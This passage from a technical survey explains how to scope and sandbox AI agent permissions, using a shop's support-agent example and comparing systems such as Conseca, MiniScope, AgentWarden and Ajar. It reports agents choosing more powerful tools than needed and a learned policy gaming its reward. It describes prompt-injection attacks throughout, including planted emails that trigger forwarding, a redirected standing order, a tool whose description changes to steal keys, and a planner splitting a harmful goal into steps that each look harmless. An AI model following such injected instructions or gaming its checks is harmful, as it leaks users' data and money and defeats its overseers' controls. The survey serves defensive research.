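The delivery address stays in because customers ask where a parcel went. The last line matters most because it blocks everything the file doesn't list, including anything the author forgot. The manifest covers every level except invocation, because whether a step needs a refund depends on the email. *SkillScope* (2026) notes that an action that is legitimate under one task can be excessive under another. Deriving a narrower scope from each task is a separate problem.

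A manifest limits an agent's access but does not grant any. In *Agent libOS*, an operation needs a capability for the resource and must also fall within the manifest's limits. If the refund tool's publisher declares that the tool can pay any amount but the shop's manifest sets a limit of €50, the agent can refund at most €50. If the manifest permits deletion but the database account does not, the deletion still fails.

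### The confinement condition

Bhardwaj gives a formal version of the comparison between an action and a manifest. A capability is a pair (r, ℓ), where r is a type of resource and ℓ an access level. There are four levels, in the order none < read < write < admin, and eight types of resource, including files, the network, the shell and databases. D is the set of capabilities declared in the manifest. For each action a, req(a) = (r, ℓ) is the least capability that the action requires. The sandbox allows the action only if

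there is a pair (r, ℓ′) in D with ℓ ≤ ℓ′.

To permit an action, the declaration D must include the resource the action uses, at the required level or a higher one. If D contains (files, write), the agent may also read files, but it may not run a shell command unless D has an entry for the shell.

This vocabulary is too coarse for the shop. The refund tool adds entries to the database, so the shop would have to declare (database, write), which would also cover deleting every order. Ordinary web requests count as reading the network, although a script can send a customer's data out in the web address it requests. The condition still works if the shop replaces the eight types with narrower resources, such as refund entries, and adds limits on arguments. It also has to test each action against the entry for the tool that attempts it, as three examples show.

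| Action | What it requires | What the manifest declares for that tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund tool pays €40 on order 1041 | Adding a refund entry of €40 | Adding entries of up to €50 on existing orders | Allowed |
| A script connects to the database and adds a €45 refund entry | A network connection, and adding an entry | Two folders, no network | Refused |
| A reply to a customer also goes to the parcel carrier | Sending mail to the carrier | Sending mail to the customer who wrote | Refused |

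The script's refund is below the cap and the agent as a whole may add refund entries, so the action could pass if the software pooled the capabilities of all five tools into one set. The email to the carrier might have been the most helpful thing the agent could do, but the shop didn't think of it. The €40 refund passes whether or not the customer deserves it, a limit of access control that Bühler and colleagues call a semantic gap.

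Bhardwaj derives a guarantee from the condition: no action exceeds the declared capabilities. It depends on four assumptions:

- nothing can break out of the sandbox
- the agent has no ambient authority, so capabilities are its only source of rights
- the agent cannot forge a capability
- the sandbox checks every action

If scripts could read a file containing a database password and could also reach the database, that would violate the assumption about ambient authority. Given all four assumptions, the result is close to a restatement of the check. In practice, it is useful as a list of what the builder of a sandbox must get right. Bhardwaj therefore calls it a design theorem, and his tool, SkillFortify, does not include a sandbox that enforces it.

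SkillFortify examines code before installation. If its analysis finds no violation, it guarantees that none of the operations it models exceeds the declaration. This suits third-party extensions, whose code exists before the agent starts. The analysis can't cover scripts that the support agent writes later, and it may miss code that assembles a network address while running, as the maps tool does.

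### Checks before the agent starts

An install-time check can reject an agent's configuration before the model produces any text. This takes less work than stopping a bad action later, and a developer is present to correct the mistake.

One such check compares an extension's code with its declaration. SkillFortify infers the capabilities an extension needs from its contents. For example, a web address implies that the extension needs at least to read from the network, and a shell command implies that it needs to run programs. If the tool infers a capability that the extension did not declare, it reports a violation. This catches undeclared access but does not stop an attacker who declares everything. SkillFortify therefore also lets an organisation set the capabilities it is willing to allow and rules out any version of an extension that requires more. If the shop does not allow shell access,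 a parcel-tracking extension that openly requests it would be rejected even if its author were honest.

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify's scanner on 540 generated extensions, half of them malicious. It flagged 250 of the 270 malicious extensions and none of the harmless ones. False alarms would probably be more common in practice, because real extensions often run other programs and contact the network for good reasons. Matching against known attack patterns was enough to detect all 250, so the test provides little evidence about how well comparing inferred capabilities with declared ones works. The scanner missed all eight extensions that used the name of an organisation's private package, because nothing inside such an extension shows that the name belongs to someone else.

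Madatha's system checks an agent's definition at installation. Each agent belongs to one of five tiers, and the system refuses to install a definition that lists a tool outside the agent's tier. An agent in the read-only tier can't have a shell, for instance. The system refused all 15 over-privileged definitions that Madatha constructed, but he stresses that this confirms only that the check works as written, not that it helps in the field. The top tier allows every tool, so a developer can avoid refusals by moving an agent there.

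A declaration can pass an install-time check and still not be enforced at runtime. Madatha's system translates one definition for seven coding tools, and in June 2026 he found that several of them, including Codex and Windsurf, did little or nothing to enforce an agent's declared permissions while it ran. For MCP servers, AgentBound combines a check at launch with enforcement at runtime. It aborts the launch if the server's manifest doesn't cover the requested permissions, and otherwise confines the running server to the permissions it was granted.

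The approval also loses its value when the tools change. Bühler and colleagues describe a weather tool that behaves normally until the third call, after which its description changes to include instructions to read configuration files and retrieve secret keys. Surapani and colleagues recommend fresh approval whenever someone adds a tool or changes its interface, even if the agent's own code is the same. *Agent libOS* records a fingerprint of the manifest's contents with each approval, so an auditor can see which version a person approved. The shop would also need to record fingerprints of its tools, because the program behind the name issue_refunds can change without any change to the manifest.

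### Too broad and too narrow

An overly broad scope is easy to tolerate because it may cause no trouble for months. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. If the user signs in with an older type of access token, the agent gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, for every repository the user can reach. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. According to a report they cite, an attacker's instruction in a public repository steered an agent with such access into publishing its user's private repositories. A token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented this.

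Unneeded permissions also matter without an attacker, because models use them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. They also cite a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed, so declaring permissions evidently doesn't ensure that they are the right ones. An agent's needs are probably harder to determine than a workflow's, because workflows mostly follow steps that someone wrote down in advance.

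An overly narrow scope causes trouble immediately. The user who asked for a summary of issues may next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the read-only token doesn't allow that. Parkinson and colleagues expect such users to approve broad increases in scope so that they can get on with their work, and they cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Surapani and colleagues expect repeated requests to lead to blanket grants, such as "remember my approval", and heavy procedures to drive people towards unregistered agents. At the shop, an employee annoyed by refusals could start the agent under the owner's account, where none of the limits would apply. These predictions are plausible, but neither paper measures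 how often people react this way.

The shop can compare the two kinds of error for a single capability. Suppose the job would use it n times a month and each refusal costs b, while the chance of misuse in a month is p and the harm would be h. Granting it is worthwhile if

n × b > p × h.

If 30 emails a month require a message to the carrier and an employee spends four minutes on each refusal, the narrow scope takes two hours of staff time a month. Letting the agent write to any address would save that time but create a large risk. Adding only the carrier's claims address would save the same time with much less risk. The shop can measure n and b from its records, but p is mostly a guess. This is a reason to widen a scope only as far as needed to end the refusals, since the choice then depends less on that guess.

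Counting blocked attacks is a poor way to evaluate a scope, because an agent that can do nothing would score perfectly. Surapani and colleagues want evaluations of least privilege to also measure wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a way to reduce the conflict. The agent holds a small baseline of rights and can obtain more within an envelope set by its owner, much like the outer limit M. Each extra right expires after a time and draws on a budget while the agent holds it. They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and the amount drawn rises with repeated requests. The model sees these amounts and can choose a tool that uses less of the budget or give a right back early, while software outside the model enforces the budget. The proposal has no experimental results yet, and a model has no inherent reason to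 save its budget, so it is unclear whether showing it the amounts would change what it does.

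## Deriving an agent's permissions from its task

The shop's manifest lets the support agent issue a refund whatever email it is reading, even one that only asks when a parcel will arrive. This is acceptable because the job is small and the cap is €50. A fixed manifest works much worse for a general-purpose assistant. Its owner may ask it to delete old newsletters on Monday and summarise the inbox on Tuesday. The manifest would have to allow deletion for Monday's task, which is more access than Tuesday's task needs. Parkinson and colleagues add that such an agent works across several systems at once, through access controls designed for people and ordinary services.

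*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) also uses deletion as an example. Whether an agent should delete an email depends on what the email contains, why the user wants it gone and whether the account is for work or private use. Nobody can foresee every combination, so a fixed rule allows too much in some situations and too little in others.

Their small experiment illustrates this. They built an agent for a Linux computer, with tools for files and email, and gave it 20 tasks, such as backing up important files by email. Under a fixed policy that blocked every change to the system, the agent could not complete any of them, because each involved writing something. Under another that allowed everything except deletion, it completed 12.2 tasks on average, but the policy did not stop it from following instructions in a planted email to forward emails about security vulnerabilities.

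The alternative is a narrow policy for each task, but someone or something has to write it. This is the policy specification problem. A security expert could write a good policy, but not for every request a user types. Software can't look up the permissions a task needs either. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers who measured excess permissions in phone apps and cloud accounts could work out what a program needed from its manifest or its logs. A task that somebody has just typed has no manifest, and a right that the task never uses leaves no trace in a log.

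An example from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work and prompt injections that try to divert the agent, shows how narrow the policy has to be. A user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by 100, so the agent has to change standing order 7 from 1,100 to 1,200. An injection in the same notice asks it to redirect standing order 6 to the attacker's account. Both calls use the same tool, so a policy that only lists tools must allow both or refuse both. The policy also has to cover the arguments, and the correct amount appears only in a file that an attacker may have edited.

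A task may not have a single correct policy. As the title of *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) indicates, two sets of permissions can both be minimal without either containing the other. For example, an agent might be able to find a delivery address through either a permission for orders or one for customer accounts. Each is enough, but each exposes data that the other does not, so choosing between them requires judging which data matter more.

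### Policies generated from trusted context

Conseca, Tsai and Bagdasarian's proposed system, has a language model write the policy before the agent starts work. This model is separate from the one that plans the agent's actions. It receives the user's request, the tools' documentation, some example policies and any context the developer has marked as trusted. In the prototype, the trusted context included the date, usernames, email addresses, and file and folder names, but not the contents of emails or files.

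The model writes a policy that specifies, for each command, whether the agent may use it, a pattern its arguments must match and a plain-language reason. Ordinary code then checks every proposed command against the policy. If the code refuses a command, it returns the reason to the agent, which can try something else. An injected instruction can therefore influence which commands the agent proposes but not the policy.

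The policy itself can still be wrong. In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The generated policy forbids deletion and allows Alice to send an email if the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent". The stated reason for the rule is stricter, since it limits recipients to the list of work contacts. The address pattern would accept anyone at the company, and even eve@work.com.example.net, which belongs to a different domain. The rule would also block a reply to an urgent email if the subject line didn't include that word. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that reasons and patterns agree, and suggest that a simpler language for the patterns would help.

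With Conseca, the agent completed an average of 12.0 of the 20 tasks over five trials, compared with 14.0 without any policy. The model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old. Some of the loss came from false refusals. For example, the policy blocked the agent from creating an empty summary file before writing to it, and the simple agent could not find another way. Tsai and Bagdasarian do not give a rate for such refusals.

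The security test consisted of the one planted email, far too small a sample to estimate an attack success rate. Without a policy, the agent forwarded the emails even when the user had only asked it to sort the inbox. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails". When a user lets email senders choose the agent's tasks, a policy writer that can't read the emails has to either allow a great deal or block the work.

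Conseca also checks one action at a time. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this. The planning model reads everything, including hostile text, so a hijacked planner can predict what the policy will allow and pursue a harmful goal through steps that each look harmless.

### The smallest permissions for a plan

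Software can calculate part of the answer without a model's judgement. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, do this for services that use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without handing over the password. Under OAuth, each service divides its operations into permission bundles, such as reading mail or full access to mail. (OAuth's own name for a bundle is "scope", but an agent's scope may combine many bundles.)

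MiniScope reads the service's public documentation to find which operations each bundle allows. It ranks one bundle above another if the first allows everything the second does and more. The bundles' names are not a reliable guide to this ranking. In Outlook, for instance, Mail.ReadWrite does not allow everything that Mail.Read allows, despite its name.

The agent submits its plan as a list of calls. A solver then looks for the cheapest set of bundles that covers the plan:

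minimise Σ cost(v) × x(v), so that at least one chosen bundle covers each call

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver chooses bundle v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of operations that v allows. Suppose a mail service has a reading bundle with two operations, a sending bundle with one and a full-access bundle with six. A plan that reads an email and answers it could use reading plus sending, which allow three operations in total, or full access, which allows six, so the solver chooses the two smaller bundles. Real services need a solver because their bundles overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations appear in more than one bundle.

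This cost measures the size of a bundle, not the harm it could do. A bundle that allows one kind of reading and one kind of deletion has a lower cost than a bundle that allows ten kinds of reading. Developers can substitute a different cost, but then they have to decide how much worse it is to delete something than to read someone's calendar.

If the plan needs bundles that the agent doesn't have, MiniScope prompts the user, who can refuse or allow the access once, for the session or permanently. A program between the agent and the services keeps the real credentials and checks each call against the granted bundles. A permanent grant remains after the task that justified it ends, so *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each call correctly and keeping an agent's rights small over its whole lifetime.

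Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on about 2,600 requests that a language model had written for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They measured the size of the permissions, the delay and the number of confirmations, none of which shows how many attacks the system would stop. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. The solver also found excess permissions in six connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested permissions for 50 operations when its tools needed 32. The extra permissions included changing and deleting emails, although the connector advertised read-only functions.

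MiniScope's main weakness is that it calculates the least permission for the agent's plan, which may differ from the user's task. If a hostile email has added a step to the plan, the solver will also calculate the permission for that step. MiniScope also doesn't check a call's arguments, so once the user has allowed the agent to send mail, it can send mail to anyone. Both calls in the rent example would fall within the same bundle.

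### Limits for one request or one step

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) introduces PAuth, which treats the user's request as the authorisation. Ordinary OAuth requires a broad grant even for a specific request, so a user who wants one particular transfer has to give the agent the right to make transfers in general. In PAuth, each server involved in a task uses the request to determine which call it should receive. That call can contain symbols for values that are not yet known.

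A shop employee might ask the agent to refund the price of the broken mug in order 1041. The refund server would then expect one refund on order 1041, for the mug's price in the orders database. A refund on another order would not match. No separate permission is needed, and none remains afterwards. In tests of PAuth on AgentDojo and on a network of several servers that exchanged signed messages, conventional authorisation let through calls that the user's task did not imply.

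The symbols help with the rent example because the bank's server could set the expected payment to "the new amount in the landlord's notice" without having the number. But if an attacker changed the number in the notice, the wrong amount would presumably match that description too. The method also needs a specific request, since a refund server can't derive a limit on refunds from "sort out the complaints in the inbox".

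According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), AgenTRIM instead restricts the tools offered to the agent at each step. In the shop, such a filter would withhold the refund tool while the agent reads an email and offer it only at a step that calls for a refund. This covers the invocation level of least privilege that Surapani and colleagues distinguish, which the shop's fixed manifest had to leave out. The filter can fail by hiding a tool the agent needs, or by offering one it doesn't need because hostile text has changed what the next step appears to be.

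Even a faultless filter of this kind is limited, because it restricts which tools an agent can call but not the arguments it passes to them. Sharma and colleagues listed exactly the tools each AgentDojo task required, and these lists still allowed every call needed for 99 of the 609 attacks they examined. A filter that changes at each step could do better, since it would not make all of a task's tools available throughout. But while the rent tool is available, the agent can use it on either standing order.

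### Scope learned from logs

An agent's past behaviour might also show what each kind of task requires. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) applies this idea to OpenClaw in a system called AgentWarden, also known as Aethelgard. A small model reads the user's first message and sorts the session into one of six types, such as summarising, web research or email. A policy then selects which of 17 tools the agent may have for that type. AgentWarden lists the selected tools in the agent's instructions and adds the others to a list of tools that OpenClaw blocks. A separate program inspects each tool call.

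The policy comes from reinforcement learning, in which software tries out many choices and adjusts towards those that earn a higher reward. The reward for a session is

R = success − 0.3 × (1 − e) − 5 × (number of blocked calls)

where success is 1 or 0 and e is the number of tools the agent used divided by the number it was offered. The reward therefore favours short tool lists, provided that the task still succeeds.

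The paper's most striking figure, a 15-fold excess of tools, is the inverse of the ratio e. In a summarising task, OpenClaw offered the agent 15 tools and the agent used one, so e was 1/15, or 0.067. But a tool that goes unused in one session may be necessary in the next. Sidik and Rokach list three tools as the minimum for summarising, which would make the excess fivefold. The number of tools offered also varies within the paper, from 13 to 17.

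The average for 500 test tasks, e = 0.053, is lower than 1/17, which is possible only if the agent used no tool in some sessions. A hundred of the tasks were attacks, and the model refused 54 of them by itself. Those refusals probably make the excess look larger than it is. The figures support the claim that one version of OpenClaw offered far more tools by default than a summary requires. But they do not measure the excess in agents generally, and a tool that reads notes counts the same as one that runs shell commands.

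The learned policy failed in production tests. Both trained versions offered the agent a single tool, memory search, for every type of task. The training environment simulated tool use as a fixed share of the tools on offer, so the policy could raise e by offering fewer tools without the simulated agent lacking a tool it needed. AgentWarden now detects this failure and falls back on hand-written rules. In a comparison over 100 tasks, those rules alone cut the average number of tools from 13 to 5.8, and the learned policy cut it to 4.5, so most of the reduction did not depend on learning.

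In the 500-task test, with an agent running on a DeepSeek model, AgentWarden blocked 26% of 447 tool calls. About two-thirds of the blocked calls were attempts to run shell commands or start further agents, which AgentWarden always blocks, whatever the task. About 22 were harmless attempts to write a file. AgentWarden had little effect on AgentDojo with the same model. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 90.7% to 89.7%, and the share of the 949 attack cases in which the attack succeeded fell from 90.3% to 88.9%.

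Sidik and Rokach say the effect is small because these attacks arrive in the results of tool calls, while AgentWarden governs the calls themselves. This explanation is incomplete because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, an AgentDojo attack succeeds only if the agent then makes particular calls. AgentWarden must therefore have let most of those calls through. The more likely reason is that those calls used tools the task also needed.

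### How well models write permissions

Conseca depends on a model's ability to turn a request into the right permissions. *CreepScope* cites a 2026 paper titled *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* The evidence on models more generally is mixed.

Zhu and colleagues gave five models the agent's plan and a table of the operations that each OAuth bundle allows, and asked for the least privilege that would suffice. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver's answer in 70–83% of cases, while two open models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B, matched it in 20–34%. The models did worse when bundles overlapped heavily or a plan involved several services. For plans across several services, GPT-5's answers allowed 12% more operations than the solver's on average, while Qwen3's allowed more than twice as many.

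The test scored the models against the solver's answer, so the solver was correct by definition. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the test was easier than Conseca's task, because the models already had the plan and didn't need to infer it from a request.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) reports a study in which frontier models inferred permission boundaries. The models both left out permissions that a task needed and granted unused or sensitive ones. A stricter instruction may not be enough to fix these errors. It can help if a model simply grants too much, but a model that misjudges which permissions matter will probably refuse more of the useful calls as well.

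Sharma and colleagues measured what remains open when such permissions are in force. Attack tests can't show this, because an agent that happens to ignore an injection never reveals whether the defence would have stopped the call. Ajar, their measuring tool, puts the calls to the defence directly. From the 97 AgentDojo tasks it generates 3,551 different calls, some necessary and most not, and records which of them the defence would allow. The main score is

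leakage = harm weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ harm weight of all unneeded calls

A harmless read has a weight of 1, and an irreversible action that affects money or another person has a weight of 27. Ajar also records the share of required calls that the defence allows.

The researchers tested five defences. AC4A is the closest to Conseca, because a model writes its policy once from the user's request and the tools' documentation. Progent writes an allowlist and updates it as results arrive, and CaMeL tracks where each value came from. In Permission Assistant and the Auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a model judges each call separately. The table gives the results when Claude Sonnet 5 writes the policies or judges the calls.

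| Defence | Leakage | Required calls allowed | Attacks whose calls it would allow | Tasks completed without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 34 of 609 | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 46 of 609 | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Claude Code Auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 74 of 581 | 92.4%, 89.0% |
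| Exact list of required tools | 35.5% | 100% | 99 of 609 | Not measured |
| Exact list of tools and arguments | 0.2% | 91% | 1 of 609 | Not measured |

The researchers wrote the two lists at the bottom already knowing the answers, so these lists are not defences. They show that much tighter permissions are possible in principle, but also that choosing the right tools is not enough. A perfect list of tools cuts leakage by nearly two-thirds compared with no defence, but still leaves more leakage than any of the five defences. Exact limits on arguments remove almost all of the remaining leakage.

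AC4A and Progent left almost the same amount of privilege open, yet the agent completed 37 percentage points fewer tasks under AC4A. A task needs several calls in a row, and refusing one can make the whole task fail. AC4A allowed every required call in only 47 of the 92 tasks for which Ajar could check this.

The rent example suggests why a policy that a model writes in advance does badly. With Sonnet 5, AC4A allowed the correct new rent of 1,200 but also allowed 0 and 0.01. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it refused all three. The user's request does not contain the amount, so a policy based on the request alone can only leave the amount open or refuse the change.

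These measurements are imprecise. AgentDojo's own checks confirm only 27% of the labels that mark calls as necessary or unnecessary, and the rest follow from Ajar's rules. The defences' results also vary between runs. AC4A's leakage ranged from 9.6% to 13.6% in three runs on identical input. The ranking of the first four defences is therefore unreliable, but the gap between them and the two lists is reliable. Sharma and colleagues couldn't report how many attacks succeeded, because AgentDojo's standard attack no longer worked on their agent even without a defence. The same kind of attack succeeded in 90% of Sidik and Rokach's cases, so an attack success rate may depend more on the age and make of the model than on the quality of the permissions.

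### When the text misleads the model

The main objection to deriving permissions from text is that whoever writes the text can influence the permissions. Suppose a malicious customer emails the support agent that it must compare all recent orders to settle a complaint. If the model that derives permissions treats this email as the task, it may grant the agent access to the whole orders table, giving the attacker the access that the sandbox was meant to withhold.

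One way to prevent this is to derive the scope only from trusted input, as Conseca does. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the same principle to coding agents. In its system, CapScope, a model predicts the authority a task needs before it receives any repository text or tool output. The host program checks this prediction and turns it into a limit for the whole task, so instructions hidden in the repository can't change the limit.

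Deciding what to trust is hard. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that a long email address could contain instructions. Their prototype also trusts file names, though the sender may have chosen a saved attachment's name. Users also paste text from web pages into their requests, so Zhu and colleagues trust the user's instructions but not everything in the prompt. The more a developer excludes, the more often the policy writer lacks a fact it needs, such as the new rent.

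The support agent's task comes from a stranger's email, so the request is untrusted. The shop can still limit the agent's permissions using facts from outside the email's text. If the mail system has verified the sender's address, an ordinary database query can limit the agent's scope for this email to that customer's orders, whatever the email claims. This method can't establish whether the customer deserves a refund, because the evidence for that is in the email.

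A fixed ceiling limits the damage when the derivation goes wrong. If M is the outer limit that the shop set at design time and D is the scope derived from the task, the agent receives only the capabilities that appear in both:

S = M ∩ D

A misled model can make D arbitrarily large, but S never exceeds M, so the agent is no worse confined than under the fixed manifest. AgentWarden has a similar rule. Whatever the learned policy proposes, the agent never receives the tools for starting further agents, and it receives the shell only at a high trust level. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a ceiling for each role, a classifier that narrows it to the task and a list of forbidden combinations of permissions.

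The ceiling also makes it safer to use untrusted text, as long as the text can only narrow the scope. At worst, a hostile email can then stop the agent from handling that email, but it can't cause a leak. Narrowing the scope during the task can also reduce leakage. When Sharma and colleagues stopped Progent from updating its policy as results arrived, leakage rose from 10.3% to 16.0%, while the share of required calls it allowed hardly changed. A ceiling protects general assistants least, although they are where task-based scoping matters most. They need a very high ceiling, so a manipulated derivation could still grant far too much.

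The remaining safeguard is to require approval before the scope grows. The Model Context Protocol similarly recommends that an application start with minimal permissions and request more when it needs them. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks the agent to answer an email about an event, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent has permission only to read, so MiniScope asks the user to approve both sending and deleting. The user, who never mentioned deletion, has a chance to notice and refuse.

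How often users have to confirm a permission depends on how they answer. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that 18–60% of requests led to a confirmation, depending on the type of user. A simulated user who always chose permanent approval had to confirm only the first few requests. After that, a hostile email could exploit the same permissions without triggering another confirmation.

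MiniScope can leave approval to the user because it assumes the user can be trusted. At the shop, the user is the customer, who would gladly approve a larger refund, so a request to widen the support agent's scope has to go to an employee.

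## Enforcing the scope on files, processes, networks and credentials

A scope has no effect until software blocks operations outside it. The refund tool can enforce the €50 cap, but scripts are harder to limit because the host program can read a script but can't reliably tell what it will do. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which the company's red team wrote with coding agents in mind, gives this as the reason to enforce limits in the operating system. An application can inspect a command before starting it, but if that command starts a second program, the application can no longer see what happens.

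Lists of approved commands have failed for this reason. Willison (2026), a programmer who experiments with sandboxes, describes a case in which Snowflake's Cortex agent let a command for displaying files run without approval. An attacker used such a command to hide instructions that downloaded and ran a program.

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A rule in the kernel therefore applies to a script and every program it starts, whatever their names.

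### One script from launch to exit

Suppose a customer complains that her last three parcels came late. The agent exports her orders and writes a script that compares the promised dates with the carrier's delivery scans. The manifest gives scripts no network access, but the shop has added an exception for the carrier's tracking service, which requires a secret key. The customer's email also contained an injected instruction, so the script tries several things unrelated to parcels.

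The limits have to be in place before the script's first line runs. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that does this without administrator rights. The launcher creates a new process, which gives up its rights, waits until a supervisor program outside the sandbox is ready, and only then starts the script. Anthropic learned how much this order matters from three reported vulnerabilities in Claude Code. The program read settings from a project folder before asking the user whether to trust it. In the most direct case, a command an attacker had put in those settings ran at once.

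The script first opens the exported table, which it is allowed to read. It then tries to open a file containing the database password. On Linux, a kernel feature called Landlock blocks the attempt because the file isn't in any of the folders the launcher permitted. Seatbelt does the same job on a Mac. AGNTCY's *SHADI Sandbox (MVP)*, the documentation of a launcher for agent processes, explains that Seatbelt can also block a single file inside a permitted folder, which Landlock can't do. On Linux, the shop must therefore keep the password out of the exports folder.

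The script also needs its programming language's libraries, so the launcher has to add system folders to the list. AGNTCY's launcher also adds /etc, where many programs keep their settings, but omits all these added folders when it prints the policy. An employee who checked the printed policy would think the script could access fewer folders than it can.

Next, the script tries to write a file outside its working folder, and the same rules block the attempt. Sandlock can also hold everything a script writes in a separate layer, then apply or discard the changes when the script ends. This helps if a script crashes halfway through writing a table.

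The script then looks for other programs on the machine, such as the one that sends the shop's mail. A separate namespace, which gives a process its own view of part of the system, hides them. Linux's system-call filter, seccomp, can also refuse whole kinds of request that comparing dates never requires, such as attaching to another program's memory or mounting a disk.

Seccomp can identify which system call a program makes, but it can't read data the call points to in the program's memory, such as a network address. Sandlock hands those calls to the supervisor, which copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. If the supervisor only checked the address and let the call continue, the script could replace the address before the kernel read it.

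### The connection to the carrier

The script now tries to upload the customer's orders to an attacker's server. Landlock can restrict connections by port number, but the carrier uses port 443, as does nearly every other website. To restrict connections by domain name, the shop needs a proxy, a program that forwards traffic and checks each destination against the egress allowlist. The proxy forwards the request to the carrier and refuses the upload.

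A proxy works only if the script cannot bypass it. Many programs read the proxy's address from a setting, but a script can ignore that setting and connect directly. The shop should therefore give the script a network namespace whose only connection leads to the proxy. NVIDIA also recommends limiting name lookups to trusted servers, because a lookup can carry data out.

The allowlist still lets the script use every function the carrier's service offers, including any that accept data, so Anthropic recommends treating each entry as a grant of capabilities. The industry group CoSAI gives the example of a gym's agent whose authority specified which service it could call but not whose reservation it could change. Sandlock can narrow an entry to particular pages and kinds of request, so the shop could allow the script only to read tracking pages. But web traffic is normally encrypted, so the proxy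 can read the requests only if the script accepts a certificate that the sandbox issues. Sandlock leaves this inspection off by default, and without it controls only the address.

A credential broker keeps the carrier's key away from the script. In Deno Sandbox, a hosted product that Willison describes, the script receives a meaningless placeholder. When the script sends a request to the approved host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key. The key stays secret even if the script prints the placeholder or sends it elsewhere. In the variant used by AGNTCY's launcher, an agent that starts other programs can ask for a particular program to receive a secret, and the launcher verifies that program and delivers the secret to it directly.

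The broker prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. While the script runs, it can use the key for any request the proxy lets through, so the shop still needs the rule about pages. That access ends when the script does, whereas a stolen key would work from anywhere until someone cancelled it.

The script still has both the customer's address and a network connection. Sandlock lets the shop split the work into stages with different rights. One script reads the export and passes on only the tracking numbers. A second can connect to the carrier but can't access the export. A third compares the dates without a network connection. Wang and Zheng point out that Sandlock limits what each stage can do but not what it passes to the next, so a hijacked first stage could disguise an address as tracking numbers. Checking the format of the tracking numbers would reduce the leak but not stop it, as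 with the bill in Lampson's confinement problem.

When the script finishes, the launcher stops every program it started and deletes the working folder. At most 2 kilobytes of output go back to the model. Any file that someone keeps can still cause harm outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that the company's coding agent could alter a formatting tool installed in the project folder. The user's editor might then run that tool outside the sandbox the next time the user saved a file. A spreadsheet that an employee copies from the working folder and opens on an office computer carries a similar risk.

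### Containers, user-space kernels and virtual machines

Landlock and seccomp restrict a script that shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw that the script can exploit may defeat both restrictions at once. An ordinary container has the same weakness because it also shares the host's kernel.

A user-space kernel such as gVisor reduces the exposure. It is a separate program that answers most of the script's system calls, so few of them reach the host's kernel. A virtual machine (VM) runs a complete kernel of its own. A script that took control of this kernel would still have to break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the VM, to reach the host.

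The startup times below are approximate figures from Wang and Zheng.

| Boundary | What it shares with the host | Startup | Other costs | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Sandlock) | The kernel, and the files its rules allow | 6 ms | Needs a recent version of Linux | Developers whose agents run many short commands |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel | 300 ms | Someone has to build and update its image | Owners of services whose code they mostly trust |
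| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A small part of the kernel's functions | 200 ms | Slower system calls, and some programs don't work | Providers that run code for many customers |
| Small VM (Firecracker) | The hardware and a small hypervisor | 100 ms | Needs a processor and host that support virtualization | Anyone running code that may attack the host |

Wang and Zheng benchmarked only Sandlock and Docker themselves, so the other two start times are rougher. Still, judging by these figures, a sandbox with a stronger boundary doesn't have to start more slowly. A full desktop VM does take longer to start, because it has to boot a whole operating system.

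Startup time matters for a coding agent that runs dozens of commands a minute. But the support agent runs perhaps one script per email, and the model takes seconds to write it, so nobody would notice an extra 300 milliseconds. The shop therefore has little reason to choose a weaker boundary for speed. Whether its cloud provider offers small VMs matters more.

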